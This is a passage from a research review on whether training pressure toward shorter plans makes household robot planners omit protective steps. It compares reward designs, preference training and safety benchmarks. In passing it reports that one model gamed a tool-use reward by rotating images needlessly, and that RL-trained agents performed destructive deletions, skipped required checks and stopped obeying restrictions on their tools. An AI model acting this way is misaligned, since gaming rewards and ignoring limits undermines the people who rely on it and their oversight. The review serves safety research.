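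First-aid advice is closer to household planning because it consists of steps that a person must carry out. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 4,441 short first-aid answers. Its answers shrank from an average of 134 words to 43, but their score rose from 1.26 to 2.34 on a 0-to-5 scale that deducts points for missing steps. A medical professional who rated a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer found a similar gain.

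Four language models also checked the answers for dangerous instructions, such as removing an object stuck in a wound. At least one of them flagged 16 of the original model's 41 answers and 9 of the trained model's. Some of that drop could come from length alone, because a shorter answer has less room for dangerous instructions. The trained model's higher score for quality is better evidence that its answers became shorter without losing more of the necessary steps.

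Salvi and colleagues' model learned from short, relevant examples rather than from a length penalty, which may be why brevity did no harm. Even so, more than half of its quality scores were 2 or below, meaning the answer was too general, incomplete, wrong or unsafe. When the first answer was too short, the researchers asked for a more thorough one, but the average length rose only to 45 words and the score to 2.36.

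The training data was a more likely cause of the missing steps. The scoring followed Australian and New Zealand first-aid guidelines, and a keyword search found that the training answers rarely or never included some of the details those guidelines require. Only three answers mentioned the ratio of 30 chest compressions to two breaths. Similarly, a robot planner trained on demonstrations that end when the noodles are served, without showing the stove being turned off, would leave out that step even if it were allowed to write a longer plan.

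## Agents rewarded for taking fewer actions

A length penalty on tokens affects a robot's plan only indirectly, because most of the tokens are usually reasoning. Some developers penalize actions instead. Most of their models are software agents, for which every tool call takes time and money. A planner trained the same way would lose reward for each step it gives the robot. Few of these rewards come from robotics, so we can only infer from their formulas, not from test results, how they would affect the ninth action of the noodle plan, turning off the stove.

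### A price on every tool call

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, trained agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They argue that rewarding only correct answers makes agents wasteful. Some agents take several hundred rounds over a single question, partly because they repeatedly verify facts they have already established. The SlimSearcher reward multiplies three factors:

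reward = correctness × tool economy × token economy

Correctness is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it took. Tool economy compares an attempt with the correct attempt in its group that used the fewest calls:

tool economy = 2 / (1 + exp(δ)), where δ = (calls − fewest calls) / fewest calls

Token economy applies the same formula to the number of tokens.

If each action counts as a call, δ is 0.125 for the nine-action noodle plan, and its tool economy is 0.94, compared with 1 for the eight-action plan. Turning off the stove therefore lowers the reward by about 6%, whereas one extra action in a 40-action task would lower it by about 1%. As with the earlier group-based penalties, the step is not penalized if every successful attempt includes it, but a single successful plan without it lowers the minimum number of calls for the whole group.

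Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues also train the model to imitate its own best attempts. They sample several answers to each question, discard the wrong ones and keep the one with the highest combined economy. This could make a rare omission common. Suppose a planner leaves the stove on in one successful plan out of ten, and the developers sample eight successful plans for a task. There is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight leaves the stove on. That plan would become the training example unless its text was at least an eighth longer than that of the most concise attempt. The filter skips questions that the model always answers correctly, so a planner that never fails the noodle task would be under pressure for economy on that task only during reinforcement learning.

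The researchers trained one model with and without the comparison to the most efficient attempt. The comparison reduced the average number of tool calls by 21% to 37% on four benchmarks. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less on three of them and rose by almost six on the fourth, GAIA. This is direct evidence that rewarding efficiency can remove actions as well as words, at least in web search. It doesn't show whether all the removed actions were useless, because accuracy depends only on the final answer, and an agent could stop double-checking its sources and score just as well.

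Removing the correctness factor had a much larger effect. The agent then averaged 0.07 tool calls per question on GAIA, and its accuracy was 13.6%, compared with 69.9% for the full method. The correctness factor prevents this collapse but, like the success condition in token penalties, it wouldn't keep the stove step in the plan.

The formula offers a simple remedy because it allows a different penalty for each type of tool, although Xie and colleagues set every penalty to 1. A developer could set the penalty for switching off an appliance to zero. The extra tokens would still slightly reduce the reward, and the planner would still get no reward for the step.

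### Shorter household plans without a step cost

In *MCTS-EP*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) study household planning. Their models carry out tasks such as cleaning a pan and putting it on a counter in ALFWorld, a simulated home with text and visual versions. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.5 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise, with no explicit penalty for each action.

The pressure towards shorter plans comes from how they turn this reward into preference pairs. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several possible actions from the same situation:

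1. The search follows promising actions to a point it has not yet explored.
2. The language model proposes actions there, and a simulation continues until the task ends or the search reaches its depth limit.
3. The final reward passes back along the path, shrinking by a discount factor on the way.
4. Where the path branches, the action with the higher estimated value becomes the winner of a preference pair and the other becomes the loser.

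DPO then trains the planner on these pairs. Discounting makes a success worth less the later it comes.

Once the noodles are cooked, pouring them straight away leads to success in two actions, while turning off the stove first makes it three. With an ordinary discount of 0.95 per action, the two choices are worth about 0.90 and 0.86, so the search would tend to produce a pair in which "pour into bowl" is preferred to "turn off stove". Even a tiny difference in value is enough to create the pair, because DPO uses only which action won. Pairs built for safety could reverse this ranking.

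If the task ends once its goal condition holds, as in BEHAVIOR, the search would never try turning off the stove last. The estimates are also rough, since in one setting the researchers ran only three simulations, and some pairs could favour the stove step by chance. Before DPO, they also fine-tuned the planner on every successful path the search found, including longer ones, which would preserve some nine-action plans.

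Xu and colleagues present fewer steps as a gain. Their planner averaged 10.2 steps in the text version and 9.9 in the visual one, compared with 18.7 and 19.5 for the best earlier methods. Those methods differ in many other ways, so the more useful comparison is between two versions of the same visual planner:

| Task type | Success without DPO | Success with DPO | Steps without DPO | Steps with DPO |
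|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 87% | 87% | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Pick and place | 90% | 90% | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Clean and place | 93% | 100% | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Heat and place | 91% | 82% | 16.9 | 13.1 |

DPO removed about two steps per task without changing overall success. Xu and colleagues attribute the reduction to better common sense, such as knowing where to look for an object, and the large saving on simple pick-and-place tasks fits that explanation. On heating tasks, which are closest to cooking, the planner took almost four fewer steps but succeeded less often. On cleaning tasks, it took slightly more steps and succeeded more often.

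This is the best evidence here for the second link in the claim, that pressure towards brevity affects plans, because the trained model is a household planner and the researchers counted its actions. It provides little evidence about the third link, because they measured success and steps but not hazards. A plan with two fewer steps might open two fewer cupboards in search of a pan, or it might leave an appliance running.

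### Spare turns and minimum lengths

Developers can also discourage unnecessary actions without penalizing every action. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, trained a model, CodeVision, to answer questions about images, some of them rotated or mirrored. It writes code to turn, flip or crop an image before answering. The reward includes credit for using the tools a problem requires, and the model learned to exploit this. It could try every rotation in turn, even when the first had already fixed the image. In one example, the extra rotations spoiled a corrected image and led to a wrong answer.

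The researchers therefore penalise an attempt that uses more tool-call turns than the number of required tools plus one. The spare turn leaves room to recover from a mistake or to explore. The penalty is 0.5, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Two other penalties cover poorly aimed crops and unnecessary rotations. Removing pointless actions can clearly help, since accuracy on V*, a test of fine visual detail, fell from 83.7% to 71.2% without the three penalties.

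If the eight noodle actions were the required tools, turning off the stove would use the spare ninth turn and incur no penalty. But if the robot had already used that turn to pick up a dropped bowl, turning off the stove would bring the total to ten turns and incur a penalty of 0.5. Because the limit applies to turns rather than operations, the planner could avoid the penalty by combining two operations in one turn, as CodeVision sometimes does.

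Other parts of the reward could either discourage or encourage the ninth action. CodeVision earns one bonus for following the required sequence exactly, with no redundant steps, and the ninth action might lose it that bonus. It earns another for a correct answer that used an optional tool, and the ninth action might help it earn that one. If the developers added "turn off stove" to the required tools, the limit would rise to ten turns and the step would earn a ninth of the credit for required tools.

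Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models whose training discourages stopping too soon. The reward depends on a series of checks, and the first failed check determines its value. An agent that exits before making a minimum number of tool calls gets −0.1, whether or not its solution passes the test. Poolside tuned the minimum to discourage agents from giving up before verifying their solutions. Above the minimum, extra calls don't lower the reward unless the agent runs out of time or steps, or a call produces an error.

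If the minimum were nine actions, the eight-action noodle plan would get −0.1 instead of 1, a loss that would far outweigh any of the penalties on the ninth action. But wiping the table would satisfy the rule just as well as turning off the stove. If the minimum were eight or fewer, both noodle plans would earn 1. Even so, Poolside's reason for the rule shows that a success test alone didn't reliably make its agents check their work.

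Poolside reports that reinforcement learning tends to make models stop following instructions that restrict how they work, such as which tools they can use, unless earlier training explicitly teaches them to. A robot planner could stop including protective steps in the same way, even if training didn't penalize it for taking more actions.

A more selective approach defines padding by what an action does. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes penalties for the third consecutive run of the same command, for commands that do nothing or only wait, and for printing fixed text that neither inspects nor changes the task's state. Turning off the stove changes the state, and checking a burner inspects it, so neither would normally count as padding. The rules would need adapting for a kitchen, where a step like "wait for boil" is a necessary part of the task.

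### Comparing a plan with a reference

A developer with a good example plan can reward the planner for matching it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboGPT-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter household planner this way. Their reward is

0.2 × format score + 0.8 × (length of longest common subsequence / length of reference plan)

The longest common subsequence of two plans is the longest list of actions that appears in both in the same order, even if other actions come between them. The researchers chose it because simpler matching can reward a model for adding actions until some happen to match, or give full credit for the right actions in the wrong order.

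Extra actions don't lower the score under this formula, because it divides by the length of the reference plan rather than the planner's own. The table shows the results for three versions of the noodle plan. The last column uses a stricter alternative, which gives credit only when the same action appears at the same position.

| Noodle plan | Subsequence score, reference leaves stove on | Subsequence score, reference turns stove off before pouring | Position score, reference leaves stove on |
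|---|---|---|---|
| Eight actions, stove left on | 8/8 | 8/9 | 8/8 |
| Nine actions, stove off before pouring | 8/8 | 9/9 | 6/8 |
| Nine actions, stove off at the end | 8/8 | 8/9 | 8/8 |

If the reference plan turns off the stove before pouring, leaving out that step lowers the total reward by about 0.09. Turning off the stove at the end lowers the reward by the same amount, although it is safer than leaving the stove on. If the reference plan leaves the stove on, adding the protective step doesn't change the subsequence score. Adding it before pouring lowers the position score, because every later action is then in the wrong place.

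The subsequence reward, which allows protective steps, also worked best for ordinary planning. It raised average success on EB-ALFRED, a household benchmark, from 42.0% to 55.3%, compared with 43.7% for a step-by-step match. On long tasks, success rose from 26% to 50% with the subsequence reward but fell to 20% with the step-by-step reward.

*EmbodiedBrain* (2025), by the ZTE NebulaBrain Team, describes a planner whose reward comes partly from a separate language model that loosely compares each plan with a reference answer. That model is told to deduct points for missing critical steps and for meaningless or repetitive ones, and to give a low score if the plan refers to an object that isn't in the reference. In a plan for cooking noodles, "turn off stove" would probably pass, because the reference has to mention the stove. Moving a towel away from the burner would be more likely to lower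 the score if the reference never mentions a towel.

In one example, the planner has to wash an item of food and put it in the refrigerator. It turns off the faucet after washing and closes the refrigerator door at the end, although the request mentions neither step. Much of its training data comes from expert demonstrations in ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks, so it may have copied these steps from those demonstrations. The example shows that a planner rewarded for matching references can include protective steps, but not how often it does.

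### Penalties for dangerous actions

Reference plans are of little use when there are many acceptable ways to do a task. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) lets the agent choose how to do the task and penalises specific bad actions. Fixed rules check each action against the state of the environment just before it. A forbidden action lowers the reward for the tokens that produced it. An action that meets a pending obligation, such as completing a required check, earns a credit. The agent still gets its usual reward for success.

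The researchers tested this on TerminalBench, where agents enter real commands in an isolated computer environment. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five random seeds. With training on success alone, the model averaged 3.71 violations per attempt, such as destructive file deletions. With the penalties, it averaged 0.66. Success was 12.2% without the penalties and 9.7% with them, a difference within the variation between seeds. Both success rates are very low, so the result may not hold for an agent that usually completes its tasks.

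The safer agent took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about four for the agent trained only on success. A penalty on every action would have discouraged this increase.

Li and Shi ran simpler tests in system administration and customer service, with rules such as reading something before changing it. Agents trained only on success learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. With penalties, credits and a few demonstrations, agents followed the rules in almost every attempt. Reading before changing is effectively a protective step, and agents skipped it even though their reward had no length penalty. This supports the third link in the claim, that unrewarded steps are vulnerable, but weakens the fourth, because it shows that agents can omit such steps without pressure to be brief.

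### Turning an omission into an action

Leaving a burner on is a harder case for this method than deleting a file. Li and Shi's first design rule is to "penalize commission, never omission". They warn that an agent can avoid punishment for a lack of progress by doing nothing. In their experiments, training with penalties and no reward for success reduced success to zero on every seed.

Their own method could get around this for the stove in two ways. The simpler is to forbid an action that is dangerous only because an earlier step is missing. For example, a rule could penalise the planner for declaring the task finished while a burner is on. The rule engine would need only the proposed action and the state of the stove. If the simulator ends the task as soon as the bowl is on the table, the rule would have to penalise placing the bowl while a burner is on, so the planner would learn to turn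 off the stove first.

The developer could also treat turning on the stove as creating an obligation to turn it off, and reward the planner for doing so. If training also penalizes each action, this reward must exceed the penalty for the extra step, as in the earlier break-even calculation. The planner should receive the reward only once per task, or it could switch the stove on and off repeatedly to get more, much as CodeVision kept rotating images.

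The credit may be essential, because penalties don't necessarily teach an agent what to do instead. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes trying to reduce unnecessary tool calls by training agents on examples of bad calls. When a request could refer to more than one contact, the agent should have asked which one the user meant, but none of the trained versions learned to ask. Li and Shi likewise found that learning was slower and less stable without the credit. They also add a few demonstrations of the correct behaviour, because a planner that never turns off the stove can't be rewarded for doing so.

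The design rule can cover an omission if someone has identified the hazard and written a rule for it. A burner is easier to anticipate than a towel that happens to be lying beside it. Li and Shi chose their penalties by hand and describe finding them automatically as an open problem.

### Measuring step costs and safety together

No published experiment appears to have trained a household planner with a penalty for each action and also measured its safety. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) tests whether household planners deal with a hazard before continuing their task, but it doesn't vary how the planners were trained.

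*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) comes closer by scoring speed and safety separately. In one scenario, an agent has to migrate a database. Overwriting the database's structure in a single step earns a visible speed bonus of 2 but incurs a hidden penalty of 10 for permanent data loss. However, the bonus belongs to one dangerous shortcut, whereas a step cost applies equally to every action, including harmless ones.

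Researchers could start by testing the two versions of Xu and colleagues' planner, which would cost less than a new training run. The versions have the same overall success rate, but one takes about two fewer steps. Researchers could replay the household tasks and count how often each version leaves a refrigerator open or an appliance running. A difference would show whether any of the missing steps had been protective, but it would need careful interpretation because DPO also changed how the planner searches for objects.

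## Safe-Align: preference training on household plans

In April 2025, Huang and colleagues used preference training to make household plans safer. In one of their examples, a planner told to "cook some food" completes the task but leaves the stove on. Their method, Safe-Align, trains planners on pairs of plans in which the safe one is always preferred. The study tests whether these pairs can teach a planner to include protective steps. The researchers didn't vary the pressure towards brevity, so the study can't show whether that pressure removes such steps.

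### A safety test for household plans

The researchers first built a benchmark, SafePlan-Bench, which checks two kinds of constraint:

- Process constraints: every action must be safe at the moment the planner takes it. Pouring cleaner straight onto the floor violates one, because someone could slip.
- Termination constraints: the final state must be safe. A stove left on violates one.

A plan with even one violation counts as unsafe. The checker is a program that uses fixed tables to link actions and object properties to eight categories of hazard, such as fires and falls. Huang and colleagues chose tables because language models had proved unreliable as safety judges, but the checker can only detect hazards that someone has entered in the tables.

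The benchmark's own dataset, SafeRisks, contains 2,027 household tasks. To find realistic hazards, the researchers ran several planners in VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR and looked for dangerous mistakes. Some planners took food out of a refrigerator and left the door open, a mistake people might not think to test for because closing the door seems obvious. Language models playing roles such as firefighters and parents then wrote more tasks based on these mistakes.

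The study measures task success separately, by comparing a plan with a reference plan. A plan succeeds if, at any point, the objects that the reference plan changes are in the states and positions they have at the end of the reference plan. A stove that is off at the start and end of the reference plan doesn't count as changed, so a plan that leaves it on can still succeed. Turning it off is therefore a protective step here too, and adding that step at the end doesn't undo the success.

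### Safe plans and their unsafe copies

Huang and colleagues made 1,809 preference pairs in four steps:

1. They took safe plans from ActivityPrograms, an existing collection of household plans that run in VirtualHome. They left out tasks that needed little reasoning.
2. They gave each safe plan to a language model with a prompt to make it unsafe.
3. They checked that the simulator could run the unsafe version.
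4. They reviewed the results by hand and regenerated any unsafe plan that contained no hazard or was overly short.

The language model could make the nine-action noodle plan unsafe by deleting "turn off stove" or by adding a tenth action that puts a towel on the burner. The unsafe plan is shorter in the first case and longer in the second, so the effect of the pairs on plan length depends on how often the model made each kind of change.

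### Averages instead of sums

Safe-Align adapts a method that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, developed for chat models. SimPO needs no frozen reference model. It scores an answer y to a prompt x by its average log-probability per token:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and dividing by it is length normalisation. Training minimises

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − γ)

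where γ is the margin by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's.

The noodle plans show the effect of the division. We treat each action as one unit and assume that the planner gives each of the eight shared actions a log-probability of −0.5 (a probability of 61%). The table compares the plans for two possible log-probabilities of "turn off stove".

| Log-probability of "turn off stove" | Sum, eight actions | Sum, nine actions | Average, eight actions | Average, nine actions |
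|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (82% probability) | −4.0 | −4.2 | −0.5 | −0.467 |
| −1.5 (22% probability) | −4.0 | −5.5 | −0.5 | −0.611 |

The longer plan scores lower on the sum in both cases, as a longer plan always does. It scores higher on the average if the ninth action is more probable than the average of the first eight. Length normalisation therefore removes this automatic disadvantage, but it doesn't help a protective step to which the planner assigns a low probability.

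Training on sums can make a model's answers longer, unlike ranking finished plans by them. When the winner is longer, the model has to raise that answer's probability enough to offset the disadvantage of length. Meng and colleagues found that models overcompensated and produced long, repetitive text. For one Mistral model, removing length normalisation increased the average answer length on AlpacaEval from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%. Answers also grew in two of their three other comparisons.

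SimPO's normalisation therefore restrains verbosity, but it doesn't necessarily make answers short. The same Mistral model's answers averaged 914 characters before preference training and doubled in length even with normalisation. This makes SimPO a weak example of the pressure towards brevity in the first link of the claim.

### The decision to stop

The sums in the table leave out the log-probability of ending the plan after its last action. If "turn off stove" has a probability of 82% after the eighth action, stopping there has at most 18%, or a log-probability of about −1.7. Including the stop lowers the eight-action plan's total to −5.7. The nine-action plan's total stays at about −4.2 if the planner is almost certain to stop after the ninth action, so the longer plan now has the higher total as well.

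If "turn off stove" has a probability of 22%, stopping can have a probability of up to 78%, and the shorter plan wins on both measures. When the protective step comes last, the outcome depends mostly on whether the planner gives that step a higher probability than stopping.

Safe-Align gives less weight to the actions that both plans share before they first differ. Its score is

r(x, y) = (β / number of actions) × (μ × S_shared + S_rest)

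where S_shared is the sum of the log-probabilities of the shared opening actions, and S_rest is the sum for the others. With μ set to 0.75, each shared action counts three quarters as much as a later one. Huang and colleagues observed that plans usually start safely and go wrong later, so they wanted training to focus on the later actions.

The weight also reduces a side effect of length normalisation. When the longer plan wins, the eight shared noodle actions cancel out in DPO but not in SimPO, which divides one plan's sum by nine and the other's by eight. SimPO therefore raises the log-probability of "turn off stove" with a weight of 1/9, but also lowers the log-probabilities of the shared actions with a combined weight of 1/9. Safe-Align reduces that combined weight to 1/12. The researchers tried values of μ from 0 to 1 and concluded that the shared actions should still have some weight.

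If the safe plan turns off the stove before pouring, the two plans share only their first six actions. Training on the pair then teaches the planner to choose "turn off stove" over "pour into bowl", not to avoid stopping early.

### How DPO treats length

DPO scores a plan by adding up how far training has changed each step's log-probability and multiplying by β, so it doesn't penalise length the way a plain sum of log-probabilities does. Each change is zero when training begins, so a longer plan starts with no disadvantage. If training raises the log-probability of "turn off stove" from −1.5 to −0.2, that step adds 1.3β to the longer plan's score.

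DPO tends to make chat answers longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless pairs. The preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, yet the trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a strong correlation between DPO's implicit reward and length, and proposes a correction that makes answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's.

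If the safe plans in a dataset were slightly longer on average than the unsafe ones, DPO could similarly teach the planner to write much longer plans, some of which would include extra protective steps. This is an inference from chat, where a model can always add another paragraph. The effect may be weaker in a planner, which has fewer sensible actions to add.

Park and colleagues also developed a length correction for DPO. It adds

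α × (winner's length − loser's length)

inside the logistic function, so training learns less from pairs with a longer winner. At the exact solution, this is equivalent to subtracting α points of reward per token. With α at 0.01, one of their settings, and β at 0.1, a five-token step for turning off the stove loses 0.05 points. Its odds fall by about 39% compared with training without the correction. The correction therefore weakens the lesson in exactly those pairs where the safe plan wins because it contains an extra step.

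### Safer plans with similar success rates

Huang and colleagues compared Safe-Align with DPO, SimPO and two baselines without preference training, all built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One baseline, called world-model, learned from experience in a simulated home. The other, called LoRA after an efficient fine-tuning technique, learned to imitate household plans. The last two columns show results on WorldModel, a separate set of 208 planning tasks with no matching simulator. Rouge-L measures how closely a plan matches a reference plan, again using their longest common subsequence.

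| Training | Safe plans on SafeRisks | Safe plans on WorldModel | Rouge-L on WorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model | 77.38% | 85.58% | 50.73 |
| LoRA | 78.64% | 87.02% | 54.42 |
| DPO | 81.99% | 88.46% | 47.18 |
| SimPO | 84.02% | 91.35% | 52.87 |
| Safe-Align | 86.38% | 95.19% | 53.07 |

All three forms of preference training produced safer plans than the baselines. Safe-Align's gain of almost eight points over LoRA on SafeRisks is far larger than sampling error. The ranking of the three methods is less certain, because each result comes from a single training run and the gap between SimPO and DPO is less than two standard errors.

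Safe-Align improved safety without clearly reducing task completion. On 199 test cases in VirtualHome, the success rate was 71.36% for world-model, 73.37% for LoRA and 72.86% for Safe-Align, so LoRA completed one more task than Safe-Align. Huang and colleagues give no success rates for DPO or SimPO. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, success fell from 75.38% with LoRA to 68.84% with Safe-Align, a difference of 13 tasks. That drop may be real, but it could also be due to chance.

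DPO's low Rouge-L score suggests that it disrupted planning more than the other methods. One possible reason, described in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), is that DPO can lower the loser's probability faster than it raises the winner's, which can damage answers similar to the loser. When an unsafe plan is made by editing a safe one, the loser and the winner are very similar.

These results are good evidence that preference training can change plans, which is part of the second link in the claim. They are less direct evidence that it can add protective steps when the pairs contain them, because the safety rate also rises when a planner replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

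### Unsafe endings

Across the methods they tested, Huang and colleagues found many more unsafe final states than unsafe actions. They suggest that language models can avoid an action that is dangerous in itself but struggle with hazards that build up over a long sequence of actions. A burner left on is one such hazard.

None of the compared methods added a length penalty, so the result weakens the fourth link, as Li and Shi's results with software agents did. It doesn't rule out an effect from brevity learned earlier, because the study didn't control the training its starting models had already received.

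The researchers' preliminary tests suggest that some planners overlook hazards. Adding a safety reminder to GPT-4's prompt reduced the share of unsafe plans in VirtualHome from 16.28% to 11.63%. The researchers also asked planners to rate their confidence in each action, and the average rating in unsafe plans was above 85%. A missing action receives no rating, so a planner can give high ratings to all eight actions in the noodle plan and still leave the stove on.

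### Safer or just longer

Huang and colleagues don't report the lengths of their safe and unsafe plans. Their review removed overly short unsafe plans, which suggests that some of the generated copies had lost several actions. Removing them would narrow any difference in length but might not eliminate it. If the remaining safe plans were usually longer, a planner could have learned that longer plans are safer without learning which steps prevent harm.

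Length is an easy shortcut for preference training. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines pairs in which one language model wrote the winning answers and another wrote the losing ones. Some of these pairs were trivial to tell apart by length, and formatting also revealed which model had written an answer. Safe-Align's pairs could have a similar problem, because the winners came from an existing dataset while a language model edited the losers. A planner trained on them might partly learn to avoid that model's habits.

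More pairs of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a related result, that no one can tell from human votes alone whether a feature such as length makes answers better or whether all the annotators share a bias towards it. A developer therefore has to decide how much of the preference to keep. For household plans, removing all of it could also keep the model from learning that a plan should continue until the stove is off.

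Length normalisation doesn't solve this either. It stops the score from depending automatically on the number of actions, but if the losing plans usually stop earlier, training on the pairs still makes the planner less likely to stop, whatever it does instead.

The Rouge-L scores provide some evidence against heavy padding in Safe-Align's plans. Rouge-L usually falls when a plan contains many actions that aren't in the reference, and Safe-Align's score was only slightly below LoRA's. One extra action per plan would be harder to detect. DPO's much lower score could reflect longer plans, or plans that were worse for other reasons.

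A direct test would compare the average plan length before and after training, then repeat the training with pairs in which both plans are the same length. For the noodle task, the safe plan could end with "turn off stove" and the unsafe one with "wipe table". If training on these pairs improved safety as much as before, length could not explain the gain.

Other datasets have the opposite preference, as Xu and colleagues' search-based pairs did. *HomeSafeBench* (2025), which tests models that inspect homes for hazards, built its DPO pairs by ranking attempts on how well they found hazards and breaking ties in favour of shorter ones. *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (Wang, Fei and colleagues, 2025) trained household planners on preference pairs from attempts that met the goal condition, and reported a success score that falls when a plan is longer than the expert's.

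### Pairs built at the moment of decision

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, largely avoids the difference in plan length by comparing single decisions. It lets a planner attempt a task in a simulator until the planner violates a safety condition. It then returns the simulator to the step that caused the violation and uses feedback from GPT-4o to get a safer choice from the same planner. It removes the feedback before training, so both choices follow the same history.

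In one example, the planner had cleaned an electric fan with a wet paper towel and was about to declare the task done while the sink was still running. The resulting preference pair ranks turning off the sink above "DONE". Each choice is a single action, so the number of actions doesn't indicate which is safer. The reasoning the planner writes with each action could still differ in length.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-32B in several ways and tested each version on 32 tasks from IS-Bench. They used the same tasks to choose which training checkpoint to report, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

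| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | Safety recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1 | 27.3% |
| Imitation of safe choices | 19 | 7 | 42.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 21 | 0 | 25.6% |
| DPO on single decisions | 19 | 9 | 46.7% |

Safety recall is the share of triggered safety conditions that the planner satisfied. Training on single decisions raised it by almost 20 percentage points, while DPO on whole attempts made little difference. When asked to put a peach on a dirty plate, the planner trained on whole attempts skipped wiping the plate, put the peach on it and stopped. Its training pairs favoured safe attempts, but each pair differed at many steps, so the few steps that mattered for safety had little influence.

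DPO on whole plans worked better for Huang and colleagues partly because their unsafe plans were edited copies of the safe ones, so more of the difference within each pair concerned safety. The two studies also used different models and tests, which could account for some of the difference in results.

After training on single decisions, the planner still completed ten of the 32 tasks unsafely, and in nine of those a hazard remained when it stopped.

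## Which protective steps household planners miss

Khan, Andrev and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating the brevity claim in print. In *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*, they observed that language models without clear safety instructions tend to write quick, efficient plans, which may take fewer steps but often miss important safety details.

In their system, SAFER, the planner drafts a plan, a second language model looks for hazards in it, and the planner revises it. The researchers tested SAFER on 40 tasks from COHERENT, a benchmark in which robot arms, quadrotors and robot dogs work alone or together. Another language model counted the safety violations in each plan, using 15 criteria.

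SAFER cut violations by 47%, to about 18 per task, with GPT-4o as the planner, and by 77.5%, to about 8 per task, with DeepSeek-r1. Both figures compare SAFER with GPT-4o working alone, so the DeepSeek-r1 figure also reflects the switch to a model with stronger reasoning.

Safer plans were not always longer. DeepSeek-r1's safer plans averaged 19.3 steps against 15.0 for GPT-4o, but in one of the five scenes they were both shorter (18.6 steps against 22.0) and safer (8.3 violations against 19.5). Khan and colleagues also report that safety feedback didn't add an excessive number of steps. If planners had left out safety details to save steps, putting them back should have made the plans noticeably longer. However, a planner can fix some violations, such as two robots getting in each other's way, by reordering steps, without adding any.

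The researchers did not vary length pressure in training or in the prompts, so their experiment can't show why the details were missing. A planner that fails to identify a hazard also produces a short plan, because the plan includes no steps to guard against that hazard.

If training for brevity is the main reason planners omit protective steps, they should omit a step more often when it takes more actions. Whether the step comes before or after the risky action should matter little, and pointing out the hazard shouldn't help much, because the planner has already detected it. If planners instead omit steps because they fail to detect hazards, they should do so more often when the hazard is harder to detect, and pointing it out should prevent most of the omissions.

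### Before and after the risk

IS-Bench, the household safety test by Lu and colleagues, shows whether the timing of a protective step matters. Its 161 scenarios contain 388 safety risks, each with a safety condition that applies when the planner takes a particular risky action. A pre-caution must hold before that action, such as keeping anything flammable away from a burner before turning it on. A post-caution must hold afterwards, such as turning off the stove after use. Post-cautions make up 75.8% of the total.

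At each step, the planner receives images from several cameras, a list of objects and a record of its own actions, then chooses one of 18 skills. With a general reminder to consider safety hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It met 81.5% of the post-cautions it triggered but only 16.7% of the pre-cautions. That gap of 65 percentage points is far too large to be chance, even if the commercial models were tested on only 80 of the 161 tasks, as their success rates suggest by all being multiples of 1.25%.

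A general tendency toward brevity doesn't predict this gap. A tendency to stop early, as when the coding model left the end of a file unwritten, would produce the opposite gap, because the planner would mostly miss steps that come after the risk. The number of actions required probably doesn't explain the gap either, since many pre-cautions and post-cautions take a single action. For example, switching off an appliance takes one action whether the planner does it before wiping the appliance (a pre-caution) or after using it (a post-caution).

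Lu and colleagues suggest that planners can work out many post-cautions from the written record of their actions. Once "turn on stove" is in the record, the planner can infer that the stove is on without looking at it, but it has to interpret an image to notice a bottle of oil beside the burner. Adding a text description of the initial scene improved recall more for pre-cautions than for post-cautions. Marking the position of each visible object raised by an average of 13.5 points the share of risks that planners identified before they started. Neither change reduced the length that protective steps add to a plan.

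These results seem to conflict with SafePlan-Bench, where Huang and colleagues counted many more unsafe final states than unsafe actions. But those counts depend on how many conditions of each kind a planner faces. In IS-Bench, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-72B met 19.4% of pre-cautions and 53.2% of post-cautions. At those rates, a planner that triggered all 388 conditions would still miss more post-cautions (about 138) than pre-cautions (about 76), because the benchmark contains more post-cautions.

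### Telling the planner about the hazard

Lu and colleagues also tried two stronger prompts. One told the planner to identify the risks and then plan steps to deal with them. The other listed the exact safety conditions and required the planner to meet them. The table shows the share of triggered conditions that three planners met with each prompt.

| Planner | Type of condition | General reminder | Reasoning about risks first | Exact conditions |
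|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Pre-caution | 16.7% | 44.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4o | Post-caution | 81.5% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pre-caution | 30.3% | 62.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Post-caution | 90.5% | 84.9% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pre-caution | 23.5% | 51.7% | 91.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Post-caution | 82.4% | 82.7% | 86.2% |

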